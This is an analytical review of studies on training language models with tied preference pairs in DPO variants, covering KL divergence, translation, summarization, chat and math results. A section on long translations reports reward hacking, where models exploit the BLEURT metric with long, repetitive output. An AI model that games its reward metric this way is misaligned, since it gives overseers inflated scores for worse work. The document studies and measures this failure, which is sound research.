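DPO-RK and DPO-D keep the implicit rewards of equally good answers close together, even on unseen pairs. Chen and colleagues argue that training on ties also leaves the policy with a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy at the end of training. They support this with a theoretical argument and three series of training runs.

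The policy's quality at a given KL divergence matters more than a small divergence in itself, which a developer can always get by raising $\beta$ or training less.

### The ideal policy leaves an even pair alone

Suppose judges prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability $\gamma$. The Bradley-Terry model fits their verdicts best when $\sigma(d) = \gamma$, which makes the ideal margin equal to the log odds, $\log\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$. The margin is also $\beta$ times the change in the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Putting the two together gives the ideal DPO policy $\pi^*$:

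$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Chen and colleagues take this result from *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), by Angelica Chen, Sadhika Malladi and others. If the two responses are equally preferred, $\gamma$ is 1/2, the odds are 1, and the ideal policy has the same ratio as the reference policy. Chen and colleagues see this constraint on tied pairs as a form of regularization.

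When $\beta$ is small, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities stays close to its value under the reference policy only if the preference is very nearly even. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 60% preference multiplies the ratio by 58, and a 90% preference by about 3.5 billion. At $\beta = 1$, the factors are 1.5 and 9.

The first version of the paper gives the ideal margin as $\beta$ times the log odds. The extra $\beta$ is a mistake, because the exponent $1/\beta$ cancels the $\beta$ in the margin. The mistake doesn't affect the argument about ties, since the log odds of an even preference are zero and the ideal margin is therefore zero with or without the extra $\beta$.

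Chen and colleagues also prove a version for the Davidson model. They assume that judges follow that model with a known tie parameter $\nu$, and that the policy reproduces all three probabilities exactly. Because $W/L = e^d$ in Davidson's model, the same substitution gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{W}{L}\right)^{1/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{2\nu W}{T}\right)^{2/\beta}$$

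The second form follows from $T = 2\nu\sqrt{WL}$. With $\nu = 0$ there are no ties, and the first form becomes the ordinary DPO result. The paper doesn't derive a Rao-Kupper version, but the formulas for that model give a factor of $\left(\frac{W(W+T)}{L(L+T)}\right)^{1/(2\beta)}$. In every case the ratio stays the same if the two answers are equally likely to win.

### What a fixed ratio leaves open

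This argument is weaker than it looks because a margin compares the log ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of two answers, while the KL divergence averages the log ratios over the policy's own answers. If the log ratios of two tied answers both fall by 20, their margin is still zero. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise stresses that DPO's preference decisions compare policy-to-reference ratios, not the probabilities themselves.

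In an extreme case, the reference policy gives one answer a probability of one in a million, while the new policy gives it 99% and shrinks the probabilities of all the other answers in proportion. The probability ratio between any two of those other answers stays the same, so any ties among them have a margin of zero. The KL divergence is still 13.6, more than in many of the training runs below.

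The reward objective reweights answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* also describes. Two equally good answers get the same factor, so two excellent ones both become more likely and two terrible ones both become less likely. Hong, Zhang and colleagues point out a related problem in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*. The DPO loss may have several minimizers, only one of which has implicit rewards in the required linear relationship with the true reward.

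If the clear pairs already determined every answer's reward correctly, adding ties would not change the ideal policy or its KL divergence from the reference policy. Any effect must come from the ways real training departs from this ideal, and two of them seem important here.

A language model cannot set each answer's probability separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the exact correspondence between rewards and policies for tabular policies, which can set each probability separately. In a neural network, an update on a clear pair also changes the probabilities of many other answers, including those in tied pairs. Training then reaches a compromise between the clear and tied pairs, and each added tie gives more weight to leaving the ratios between answers' probabilities where they were.

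Some clear pairs also have no finite target. In the translation experiments, the BLEURT metric would pick the same winner of a clear pair every time, so $\gamma = 1$ and the ideal ratio is infinite. How far the policy actually moves depends on $\beta$ and the length of training, so training on ties could greatly reduce that movement.

Ties might also restrain a policy more selectively than $\beta$ does. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO regularizes uniformly, so it cannot always preserve performance where the reference policy is strong while improving on it elsewhere. Tied pairs add restraint only on the prompts they come from and similar ones. This is only a possibility, because keeping the ratio of two answers' probabilities fixed doesn't guarantee that either answer stays likely.

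### Chinese to English: the same quality at less than half the divergence

Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each value of $\beta$. They used 256 samples from each model to estimate its KL divergence from the reference policy, and they scored its output on the task. The translation models started from BLOOMZ, an open multilingual language model with 7 billion parameters. Half of the pairs in the Chinese-to-English data are ties.

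Each cell below gives the KL divergence, then the BLEURT score. "DPO with ties" again treats one response in each tied pair as the winner. The reference policy has a BLEURT score of 61.6.

| $\beta$ | DPO, clear pairs | DPO with ties | DPO-RK | DPO-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 174.1 / 67.7 | 51.3 / 66.0 | 48.6 / 66.9 | – |
| 0.2 | 68.1 / 66.2 | 36.4 / 66.6 | 28.6 / 66.9 | 42.7 / 66.6 |
| 0.3 | 62.9 / 66.4 | 26.2 / 66.6 | 20.2 / 67.1 | 38.6 / 66.5 |
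| 0.4 | 56.0 / 66.4 | 18.2 / 66.6 | 14.8 / 67.1 | 17.0 / 67.1 |
| 0.5 | 51.0 / 66.5 | 15.5 / 66.4 | 11.7 / 67.1 | 20.2 / 67.1 |
| 0.6 | 48.0 / 66.5 | 14.7 / 66.4 | 9.7 / 66.8 | 26.9 / 66.9 |
| 0.7 | 44.1 / 66.7 | 13.3 / 66.4 | 8.0 / 66.7 | 15.0 / 67.1 |
| 0.8 | 41.9 / 66.7 | 12.6 / 66.2 | 8.1 / 66.8 | 13.3 / 67.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.2 / 66.8 | 12.1 / 66.3 | 7.6 / 66.8 | – |
| 1.0 | 33.7 / 67.0 | 11.4 / 66.2 | 6.3 / 66.6 | 10.1 / 67.0 |
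| 1.2 | 32.0 / 67.1 | – | – | – |
| 1.5 | 29.6 / 67.1 | – | – | – |
| 1.55 | 29.0 / 67.1 | – | – | – |

(The paper lists the DPO run at 1.0 as 1.9, but it stands between 0.9 and 1.2 and is presumably a misprint.)

Excluding the run at $\beta = 0.1$, whose translations are about three times too long, DPO on clear pairs reaches its best score of 67.1 at a divergence of 29 to 32. DPO-RK reaches the same score at 11.7 and DPO-D at 13.3. Scores are also nearly equal on COMET, another learned metric, which was not used to choose the pairs: 81.1 to 81.3 for those DPO runs, 81.0 for DPO-RK and 81.1 for DPO-D.

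Ordinary DPO with ties also stays close to the reference policy, but its score never rises above 66.6. So including ties lowers the divergence even when the winner is chosen arbitrarily, and labelling them as ties avoids the loss of quality. Half-win labels would work equally well, since the DPO-D run at 0.8 is effectively a half-win run at 0.4.

The gap between 29 and 12 may overstate the advantage of training on ties. The highest $\beta$ tested for DPO was 1.55, where the divergence was still falling and the score was still at its best. It is unclear how much further a higher $\beta$ would have lowered the divergence before quality suffered.

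All the runs also used the same random seed, and some of the divergences are erratic. The divergence for DPO-D rises from 17.0 to 26.9 as $\beta$ goes from 0.4 to 0.6, although a higher $\beta$ should lower it. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain this. If the log ratio's standard deviation equaled its mean, the standard error over 256 samples would be only about 6% of the mean. Chance differences between training runs, or a few very long samples, could explain the rise. A single DPO-D figure may therefore be off by about 10, though a gap that persists over eight values of $\beta$ is harder to attribute to chance.

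### French to English: little or no shift

The French-to-English training set has about 800 clear and tied pairs, compared with about 16,000 for Chinese. Half are ties, as in the Chinese set. The untrained model scores 74.8.

| $\beta$ | DPO, clear pairs | DPO with ties | DPO-RK | DPO-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.6 / 74.7 | 35.6 / 75.5 | 46.7 / 76.3 | 48.6 / 76.3 |
| 0.2 | – | – | 19.5 / 76.4 | – |
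| 0.3 | 30.8 / 76.5 | 25.8 / 75.9 | 15.5 / 76.5 | 19.9 / 76.5 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 / 76.2 | 22.0 / 76.3 | 13.3 / 76.6 | 51.9 / 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 13.8 / 76.4 | 17.0 / 76.3 | 10.9 / 76.5 | 12.8 / 76.6 |
| 0.8 | – | – | 10.9 / 76.5 | – |
| 0.9 | – | – | 11.6 / 76.4 | – |
| 1.0 | 12.4 / 76.5 | 11.5 / 76.4 | 11.6 / 76.3 | 10.3 / 76.6 |
| 1.2 | 11.8 / 76.5 | 8.5 / 76.4 | 11.8 / 76.3 | 10.9 / 76.6 |
| 1.5 | 10.7 / 76.5 | 6.3 / 76.3 | – | – |

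Here every method reaches about 76.5 at a divergence of about 11. Ordinary DPO with ties, which did worst on Chinese, has the lowest divergences, and its scores there are only 0.1 or 0.2 points lower. On COMET, it matches the best run on clear pairs, with 86.5 at a divergence of 8.5, while DPO-RK reaches at most 86.1 and DPO-D at most 86.3.

Adding ties doesn't always bring the policy closer to the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.7, ordinary DPO ends up further away with ties than without. Extra training may be part of the reason, since the ties double the number of pairs and therefore the number of updates in each pass through the data. If anything, this makes the drop in the Chinese experiment more impressive, because the policy moved less despite the extra updates.

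### Summaries: better results close to the reference policy

Only about 15% of the pairs in the Reddit summary data are ties. The second figure in each cell is now the win rate against the 256 human-written summaries, as judged by PairRM. The reference policy's win rate is 37.5%.

| $\beta$ | DPO, clear pairs | DPO with ties | DPO-RK | DPO-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 97.0 / 67.9% | 87.7 / 63.7% | – | – |
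| 0.03 | – | 119.6 / 66.8% | – | – |
| 0.04 | – | 70.7 / 69.5% | 80.9 / 65.2% | – |
| 0.05 | 60.3 / 70.3% | 35.4 / 63.3% | 62.6 / 67.2% | 82.4 / 64.8% |
| 0.07 | 57.1 / 71.5% | – | – | – |
| 0.08 | 38.2 / 66.4% | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 26.8 / 62.5% | 17.2 / 57.4% | 40.5 / 67.6% | 54.1 / 71.5% |
| 0.2 | – | – | 22.2 / 67.6% | 39.2 / 66.0% |
| 0.3 | 10.0 / 63.7% | 4.5 / 58.6% | 12.5 / 68.0% | 22.5 / 68.8% |
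| 0.4 | – | – | – | 12.6 / 67.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.8 / 59.0% | 7.6 / 57.8% | 6.2 / 65.6% | 9.9 / 67.2% |
| 0.7 | 3.8 / 57.8% | 2.9 / 55.9% | 4.3 / 61.7% | 6.8 / 64.8% |

DPO-RK has a win rate of 68.0% at a divergence of 12.5, and DPO on clear pairs has a win rate of 63.7% at 10.0. The difference is 11 summaries out of 256, and each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is weak evidence by itself. But the other comparisons at low divergence also favor DPO-RK and DPO-D over DPO. DPO-D has a win rate of 67.2% at 9.9, nearly the same divergence as DPO. Near a divergence of 6, DPO-RK has a win rate of 65.6% and DPO has 59.0%.

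The advantage disappears at higher divergences. The best DPO and DPO-D runs both win 71.5%, at divergences of 57 and 54 respectively. Both figures are the highest of several noisy runs, and DPO-D's looks especially lucky because the runs at the neighbouring values of $\beta$ win only 64.8% and 66.0%. A developer who cares only about this win rate would have no reason to prefer a tie model here.

### The same beta can give a very different policy

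Ordinary DPO is simple to compare at equal $\beta$, because adding ties changes the data but not the loss. The three tables include 23 settings in which Chen and colleagues trained DPO both with and without ties, counting the Chinese run with the misprinted $\beta$. The divergence is lower with ties in 20 of them.

Comparing the tie models with DPO at equal $\beta$ is misleading. On Chinese translation, DPO-RK and DPO-D diverge less from the reference policy than DPO trained on clear pairs at every shared $\beta$, but on summaries they always diverge more. For summaries at $\beta = 0.1$, DPO-RK's divergence is 40.5, compared with 26.8 for DPO trained on clear pairs.

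DPO-RK's treatment of clear pairs could explain this. Its threshold requires the winner of each clear pair to lead by an extra 1.10, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means an extra 11 in the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities. At $\beta = 0.7$ it means an extra 1.6, and the two methods' divergences differ by only 0.5. The pattern isn't perfect, since the divergences are also close at $\beta = 0.05$, where the threshold should matter even more.

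When half the pairs are ties, their effect in keeping the policy close to the reference can outweigh the extra push away from it. The summarization data has fewer ties, and each may also have less effect. If the ties' margins were close to zero under the earlier DPO model that selected them, ordinary training would barely have changed those margins, and the tie loss would have had little to correct.

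On clear pairs, DPO-D is in effect ordinary DPO at half the $\beta$, so comparing DPO-D at $\beta$ with DPO at $\beta/2$ removes the difference in how the two methods treat those pairs. The main remaining difference is the tied pairs and the additional training that comes with them.

| Task | $\beta$ in DPO | $\beta$ in DPO-D | KL, DPO on clear pairs | KL, DPO-D with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.1 | 0.2 | 174.1 | 42.7 |
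| Chinese to English | 0.2 | 0.4 | 68.1 | 17.0 |
| Chinese to English | 0.3 | 0.6 | 62.9 | 26.9 |
| Chinese to English | 0.4 | 0.8 | 56.0 | 13.3 |
| Chinese to English | 0.5 | 1.0 | 51.0 | 10.1 |
| French to English | 0.5 | 1.0 | 16.7 | 10.3 |
| Summaries | 0.025 | 0.05 | 97.0 | 82.4 |
| Summaries | 0.05 | 0.1 | 60.3 | 54.1 |
| Summaries | 0.1 | 0.2 | 26.8 | 39.2 |

On Chinese translation, training on ties reduces divergence from the reference policy by a factor of 2.3 to 5. On summaries, the effect is small and inconsistent in direction. This fits the idea that how much ties restrain the policy depends on how many there are and how strongly the clear pairs would otherwise move them.

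No such matching is possible for DPO-RK, because its threshold isn't equivalent to a change of $\beta$.

### Long translations and high divergence

Some of the translation models learned to exploit BLEURT by producing long, repetitive translations. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking and identify it by translations more than 1.5 times as long as the human reference and a COMET score lower than the model's score before preference training. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues describe a more general form of the problem, overoptimization, in which a language model overfits to inaccuracies in a reward learned offline and gets worse as training continues.

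The clearest Chinese case is DPO on clear pairs at $\beta = 0.1$. It has the highest BLEURT score in the table, 67.7, but its translations are 3.01 times as long as the references. Training lowers COMET from 77.9 to 70.2 and lowers BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference, from 17.6 to 7.2. At the same $\beta$, DPO-RK's translations are 1.22 times as long as the references, and its COMET score is 80.2.

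The worst French run is a tie model, DPO-D at $\beta = 0.5$. Its translations are 4.35 times the reference length, and its COMET score is 75.1, down from 85.4 before training. Its BLEURT score is 76.1, about half a point below the normal runs. The runs at 0.3 and 0.7 look normal, so a developer who tests a few values of $\beta$ and checks only BLEURT could easily miss this failure.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a large KL divergence is a good indicator of reward hacking. Length explains part of this link. An answer's log ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer accumulates a larger one even if the policy has changed no more per token. Dividing the divergence by the length ratio gives 58 for the Chinese DPO run at 0.1 and 62 for the normal-looking run at 0.2. For French DPO-D, it gives 11.9 at 0.5 and 12.1 at 0.7. Length alone could therefore account for nearly all of the jump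 in divergence in both cases, though the division is rough because the divergences come from sampled translations and the length ratios from beam search, which looks for a highly probable translation.

The problem can occur even at a low divergence. As $\beta$ increases from 0.7 to 1.2, the length ratio of the French DPO-RK models rises steadily from 1.20 to 1.57, while the divergence stays between 10.9 and 11.8. At $\beta = 1.2$, COMET is 84.8, below the starting model's 85.4, so this run meets both of Chen and colleagues' criteria at a divergence of only 11.8. DPO on clear pairs has the same divergence at the same $\beta$, but its translations are of normal length.

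This run contradicts the advice that a larger $\beta$, or adding ties with DPO-RK or DPO-D, resolves reward hacking in translation, since the French model had both. It is unclear why its translations grew longer as $\beta$ rose.

### Later measurements

Later work adds little on KL divergence. In the 2025 published version of their paper, Chen and colleagues repeat the finding that ties strengthen regularization, even in ordinary DPO, and present the ideal-policy argument as its theoretical explanation. Their conference slides plot quality against KL divergence, and the tie models match DPO's quality at much smaller divergences. For the newer experiments on translation and mathematics, the slides give task scores but no divergences. Guo and colleagues tracked TODO's reward margins during training, but these can shrink even when the KL divergence does not.

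*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes a different way ties could restrain a policy. Training on clear pairs may make a model rely on a feature that only correlates with better answers. The post reports a theorem that adding ties reduces the weight on such features, provided that some of the tied options differ in them and an additional stability assumption holds. If length is the misleading feature, ties between short and long translations of equal quality should weaken the model's reliance on it. In Chen and colleagues' data, this would depend on BLEURT identifying bad long translations, which it often failed to do when they were repetitive.

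## Do models trained on ties give better answers?

A developer with tied pairs can drop them and run ordinary DPO, or keep them and use a tie-aware loss. Many published comparisons don't test these two options against each other, because they train both methods on the same data, ties included. That is a fair test of the losses, but it puts DPO at a disadvantage because DPO needs a winner for every pair, including ties that most developers would have dropped.

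The handicap can be large even if ties are a minority. When the clear pairs reach a margin of 2, DPO's weight on each falls to 0.12, while a tied pair whose margin has stayed near zero still has a weight of 0.5. If 20% of the pairs are ties, they account for about half of the total weight. Chen and colleagues saw something like this in their Chinese translation run at $\beta = 0.7$, where the loss on clear pairs fell, the loss on tied pairs rose, and the weights stayed high.

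In the first experiments, on translation and summaries, the tie models gave answers about as good as those of DPO without ties, often at a smaller KL divergence. Guo and colleagues, and later Chen and colleagues, used their own experiments to make the stronger claim that the answers themselves get better.

### Chat answers

Guo and colleagues tested chat answers with MT Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers out of 10. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. ODPO is DPO with a variable offset.

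| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties in training | 20% ties | Arena, no ties in training | 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.94 | 5.55 | 5.50 | 5.71 |
| TODO | 5.85 | 5.96 | 5.52 | 5.83 |
| ODPO | 5.95 | – | – | – |
| SimPO | 5.56 | 5.69 | 5.21 | 5.28 |
| KTO | 5.63 | 5.61 | 5.47 | 5.53 |

On UltraFeedback with 20% ties, TODO scores 5.96, 0.41 points more than DPO. But DPO scores 5.94 when the ties are dropped, and ODPO scores 5.95. If the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, an average over 160 answers has a standard error of 0.2, so the differences between TODO, ODPO and DPO without ties are too small to show that any of them is better.

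The Arena result is better for TODO, which scores 5.83 with ties, compared with 5.50 for DPO without them. Another strength is that people labeled these ties. However, all four methods tested both with and without ties on Arena data scored higher with them. DPO itself scored 0.21 higher, which is most of the 0.33 gap between TODO with ties and DPO without them. The tied conversations may contain better prompts or answers, or the whole pattern may be chance.

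The text of the paper doesn't match these figures. Guo and colleagues write that TODO beats DPO on MT Bench at every share of ties, and that Mistral with TODO does best without ties. In the table, TODO loses to DPO without ties and does better with 20% ties than with none. The text and table may describe runs with different thresholds, which also makes TODO's accuracy figures less certain. For Llama 3 8B, Guo and colleagues report that TODO again beats DPO at every share of ties and does best at 20%.

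### Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks

Guo and colleagues also ran six standard benchmarks. PIQA tests physical common sense, the easy and challenge versions of ARC test school science, and MMLU covers academic subjects. In HellaSwag the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, and in Winogrande it works out what a pronoun refers to. These are the averages over the six.

| Ties in training | Mistral: DPO | TODO | Llama: DPO | TODO |
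|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.24 | 71.02 | 70.75 | 71.03 |
| 10% | 70.58 | 71.06 | 70.68 | 70.86 |
| 20% | 70.78 | 71.17 | 70.42 | 70.98 |
| 30% | 65.57 | 67.37 | 70.52 | 71.13 |

Before preference training, Mistral scored 69.33 and Llama 71.06.

TODO is ahead of DPO in every row. On Mistral, TODO with 20% ties beats DPO without ties by 4.9 points, but TODO without ties is already 4.8 points ahead. Adding ties to TODO changes the Mistral average by +0.04, +0.15 and −3.65 points as their share rises, and the Llama average by −0.17, −0.05 and +0.10. With test sets of the usual sizes, such an average has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, so apart from the drop at 30% ties on Mistral, the ties made no visible difference to TODO.

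Ties don't easily explain the DPO averages on Mistral. If ties harmed DPO, the run without them should be the best of the four, but it is 4.3 points below the run with 10% ties and 3.1 points below the model it started from. It scored lower than the 10% run on all six benchmarks, with the largest gap on the easy ARC questions (69.56 against 77.21) and the smallest on MMLU. The DPO run with 30% ties has nearly the same losses, and the TODO run with 30% ties has similar but smaller ones. Perhaps the training settings were close to unstable and some runs went wrong for reasons that have little to do with ties. Repeating each run with several random seeds would test this.

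TODO's 4.8-point gain on Mistral without ties probably came more from a bad DPO run than from TODO's fixed offset, which Guo and colleagues think explains the gain. The offset added only 0.3 points on Llama, and it slightly lowered the MT Bench score of Mistral trained on UltraFeedback. If the offset were the cause, developers could benefit from TODO even without tie labels.

These benchmarks measure answer quality only indirectly. They mostly test what a model learned before preference training. *Direct Nash Optimization Beats Bigger Models with Better Data*, which covers a related method of preference training, uses reasoning benchmarks to check that scores have not fallen rather than as a target for improvement. If the MT Bench scores come from the same runs, the DPO model with an average of 66.24 gave better chat answers (5.94) than the one with 70.78 (5.55).

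### Replacing clear pairs or adding to them

Guo and colleagues replaced clear pairs with ties in their UltraFeedback sets, so a set with 30% ties kept only 14,000 of the 20,000 clear pairs. Chen and colleagues instead added their translation ties to the full set of clear pairs.

The replacement comparison is relevant when a developer can use only a certain number of pairs and must decide whether some of them should be ties. This happens when computing time is the limit, or when the developer chooses which pairs to send to judges. Developers who already have ties, including those who currently discard them, should look at the addition comparison to decide whether to keep them.

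If the score stays the same when ties replace clear pairs, as it did for TODO on Llama, then either the ties were as useful as the clear pairs they replaced, or the last few thousand clear pairs weren't adding anything either. If the score stays the same when ties are added to the clear pairs, the ties did not improve quality, though they took up half of the training steps in the translation experiments. A smaller KL divergence may still make adding them worthwhile.

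A drop in the score is also harder to interpret when ties replace clear pairs than when they are added to them. DPO's MT Bench score fell from 5.94 to 5.55 when 4,000 ties replaced clear pairs. The arbitrary choice of winners in the ties may have lowered the score, but so may the loss of 4,000 useful comparisons. If the ties had been added instead, no comparisons would have been lost, and only the arbitrary winners or the longer training could explain a drop.

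### Grade-school mathematics

For the NeurIPS version of their paper, Chen and colleagues tested their losses on GSM8K, a task with checkable answers. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that solves 70.9% of the test problems before preference training. They trained it for one pass through the data at a range of $\beta$ values. For testing, they generated answers by always taking the most probable next token, and counted an answer as correct only if the number after the final marker exactly matched the correct one.

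Chen and colleagues report that their variants improve on DPO here. They attribute this to "higher preservation of correctness", meaning the trained model keeps more of the correct answers it gave before training.

Preference training on mathematics has two effects on accuracy. It fixes some problems that the model used to get wrong, and it breaks some that it used to get right. If $k$ is the share of solved problems that stay solved and $f$ is the share of unsolved problems that become solved, the accuracy after training is

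$$0.709\,k + 0.291\,f$$

For a model that starts at 70.9%, a one-point change in $k$ therefore changes accuracy 2.4 times as much as a one-point change in $f$. If training fixes 25% of the failures and breaks 6% of the successes, accuracy rises to 73.9%. Halving the breakage would raise it to 76.0%. Matching that through more repairs would require fixing 32% of the failures.

Ties are well suited to reducing breakage because they come only from problems that the model solved on all eight attempts. A model that solves a problem 70% of the time has only a 6% chance of solving it eight times in a row, compared with 66% for a model that solves it 95% of the time. If a clear pair consists of a correct and an incorrect solution, these problems cannot supply one. Without ties, the training data would then leave them out, and nothing would counteract the side effects of training on harder problems.

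The mechanism is still indirect, because the margin between two correct solutions can stay at zero while both lose probability to a wrong solution outside the pair. Training the model to imitate a correct solution to each of these problems would address this more directly. Comparing the two methods would show whether the tie itself matters or only the presence of easy problems in the data. If Chen and colleagues kept $\nu = 1$ for DPO-D, half-win labels in ordinary DPO should preserve correctness about as well at half the $\beta$.

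GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so an accuracy near 71% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. A one-point lead in a single run would be weak evidence of a real difference, but a lead at most values of $\beta$ would be harder to attribute to chance.

### A second translation experiment

The other new experiment returns to Chinese-to-English translation, with preference data built for the translation model ALMA-R. A pair counts as tied if quality metrics rank its two translations differently. Chen and colleagues compare the best result for DPO trained on clear pairs with the best results for DPO-RK and DPO-D trained on clear and tied pairs. They report that the models trained with ties perform better on all metrics.

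This is the practical comparison, and the improvement on all metrics makes it more convincing because the model is less likely to have exploited a weakness in one of them, as some earlier translation models did with BLEURT. Counting a pair as a tie when the metrics disagree may contribute to this improvement, because training then doesn't reward the policy for gaining on one metric while losing on another.

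However, the choice of $\beta$ may have favoured the tie models. Each method's best result comes from a search over five values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.9. In the first Chinese experiment, apart from the run with overlong translations, DPO on clear pairs matched the tie models' best BLEURT score only from $\beta = 1.2$ upwards. A search that stopped at 0.9 would have shown an advantage for ties that disappears in a wider search. The ALMA-R data and metrics are different, so the same may not be true here, but testing DPO at higher values of $\beta$ would settle it.

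### Prompts unlike the training data

All the tests so far use either ordinary benchmarks or new prompts similar to those in training. Ties may matter more when the prompts are less like those in training. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (by Thornley, Semendinger and Moya) reports a test of this using the hotel recommendations described earlier. Price, distance to the convention centre, star rating and amenities determine which hotel is better. Irrelevant features, such as the street number and the size of the lobby, have a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true value in the training data.

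The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B with ordinary DPO and tested it with the correlation intact, removed and reversed. They added 30% ties and chose the winner of each at random. Some ties had a large contrast in the irrelevant features and others had little.

| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties, little contrast | 91% | 82% | 77% |
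| With ties, large contrast | 92% | 83% | 87% |

When the correlation is intact, ties make no difference. If the same is true of chat data, a benchmark similar to the training data would not show the main benefit of ties, which could help explain why TODO gained so little from them.

The models trained with ties had more training data, which could explain their better results. The researchers reply that both kinds of ties add the same amount of data, yet ties with a large contrast do 10 points better when the correlation is reversed. They also trained a small neural network on 2,000 to 128,000 clear pairs, and its accuracy in the reversed test stayed at about 25%. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% once the training set had 32,000 pairs. This makes it unlikely that more clear pairs would have had the same effect. For the language model, though, the direct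 evidence applies only to the 10-point difference between the two kinds of ties, not to the first 13 points of improvement, from 64% to 77%. When the correlation is removed, the two kinds of ties do equally well.

Ties with arbitrary winners help DPO here but lowered quality in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the winners were chosen differently. The hotel ties have random winners, so an irrelevant feature is equally likely to belong to the winner or the loser. Chen and colleagues always chose the translation with the slightly higher BLEURT score as the winner, so anything that inflates BLEURT could decide the close cases. Entering each tie once in each order, as the post also suggests, avoids this problem without changing the loss.

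A developer could also study each close pair more carefully and label the true winner. The post argues against this because it takes more work and because a judge's bias toward length or confident wording is most likely to decide the label in close cases. Another option is to look for pairs in which, for example, the better answer is shorter. Such pairs reduce the reliance on length faster than ties do, but a developer can only build them for features that somebody has thought of. Too many of them could also teach the model to penalize long answers, whereas ties stop changing a feature's weight once it reaches zero.

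The hotel task is artificial. The correlation is almost perfect, and the model chooses between two options instead of writing an answer. The task shows that ties can correct for a misleading feature, but not how often features in real preference data are misleading enough for this to improve answers.

### Evidence for dropping close pairs

Dropping ties has some experimental support. *Direct Nash Optimization Beats Bigger Models with Better Data* reports a test in which a model trained on fewer but higher-quality pairs won 11.60% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. A model trained on more but noisier pairs, and for more steps, won 9.60%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference could be chance. More importantly, the noisier pairs were all labeled with a winner.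 The result therefore supports leaving doubtful pairs out of a loss that requires a winner, as DPO's results in translation also suggest, but it doesn't show how a model would do if trained on the same pairs labeled as ties.

Among the studies that compare dropping ties with keeping them as ties, one of the clearer results in favour of keeping them comes from video generation. Lian and colleagues' generator scored higher on human fidelity and motion when its reward model was trained on pairs of good videos as ties, with each video counted as half a win.

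Discarding pairs can also waste less than it seems to when developers select them from sampled answers. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Qwen2 sampled several answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst for DPO. With eight answers, this uses one of 28 possible pairs. No person has judged the other 27, so leaving them out wastes no paid labour, and the developer can make as many ties as needed later. Using them would take training time, and it's an open question whether training on more prompts would be a better use of that time.

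The language models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters. The experiments with DPO-RK, DPO-D and TODO also use fixed sets of pairs, while many developers now collect new answers from the policy as it trains. *Direct Nash Optimization Beats Bigger Models with Better Data* found that training on a model's own new answers worked better than DPO on existing UltraFeedback pairs, even when those pairs were filtered for a large margin. Ties would become more common during such training, at least on tasks like GSM8K, because as the model improves, it solves more of the problems on every attempt.
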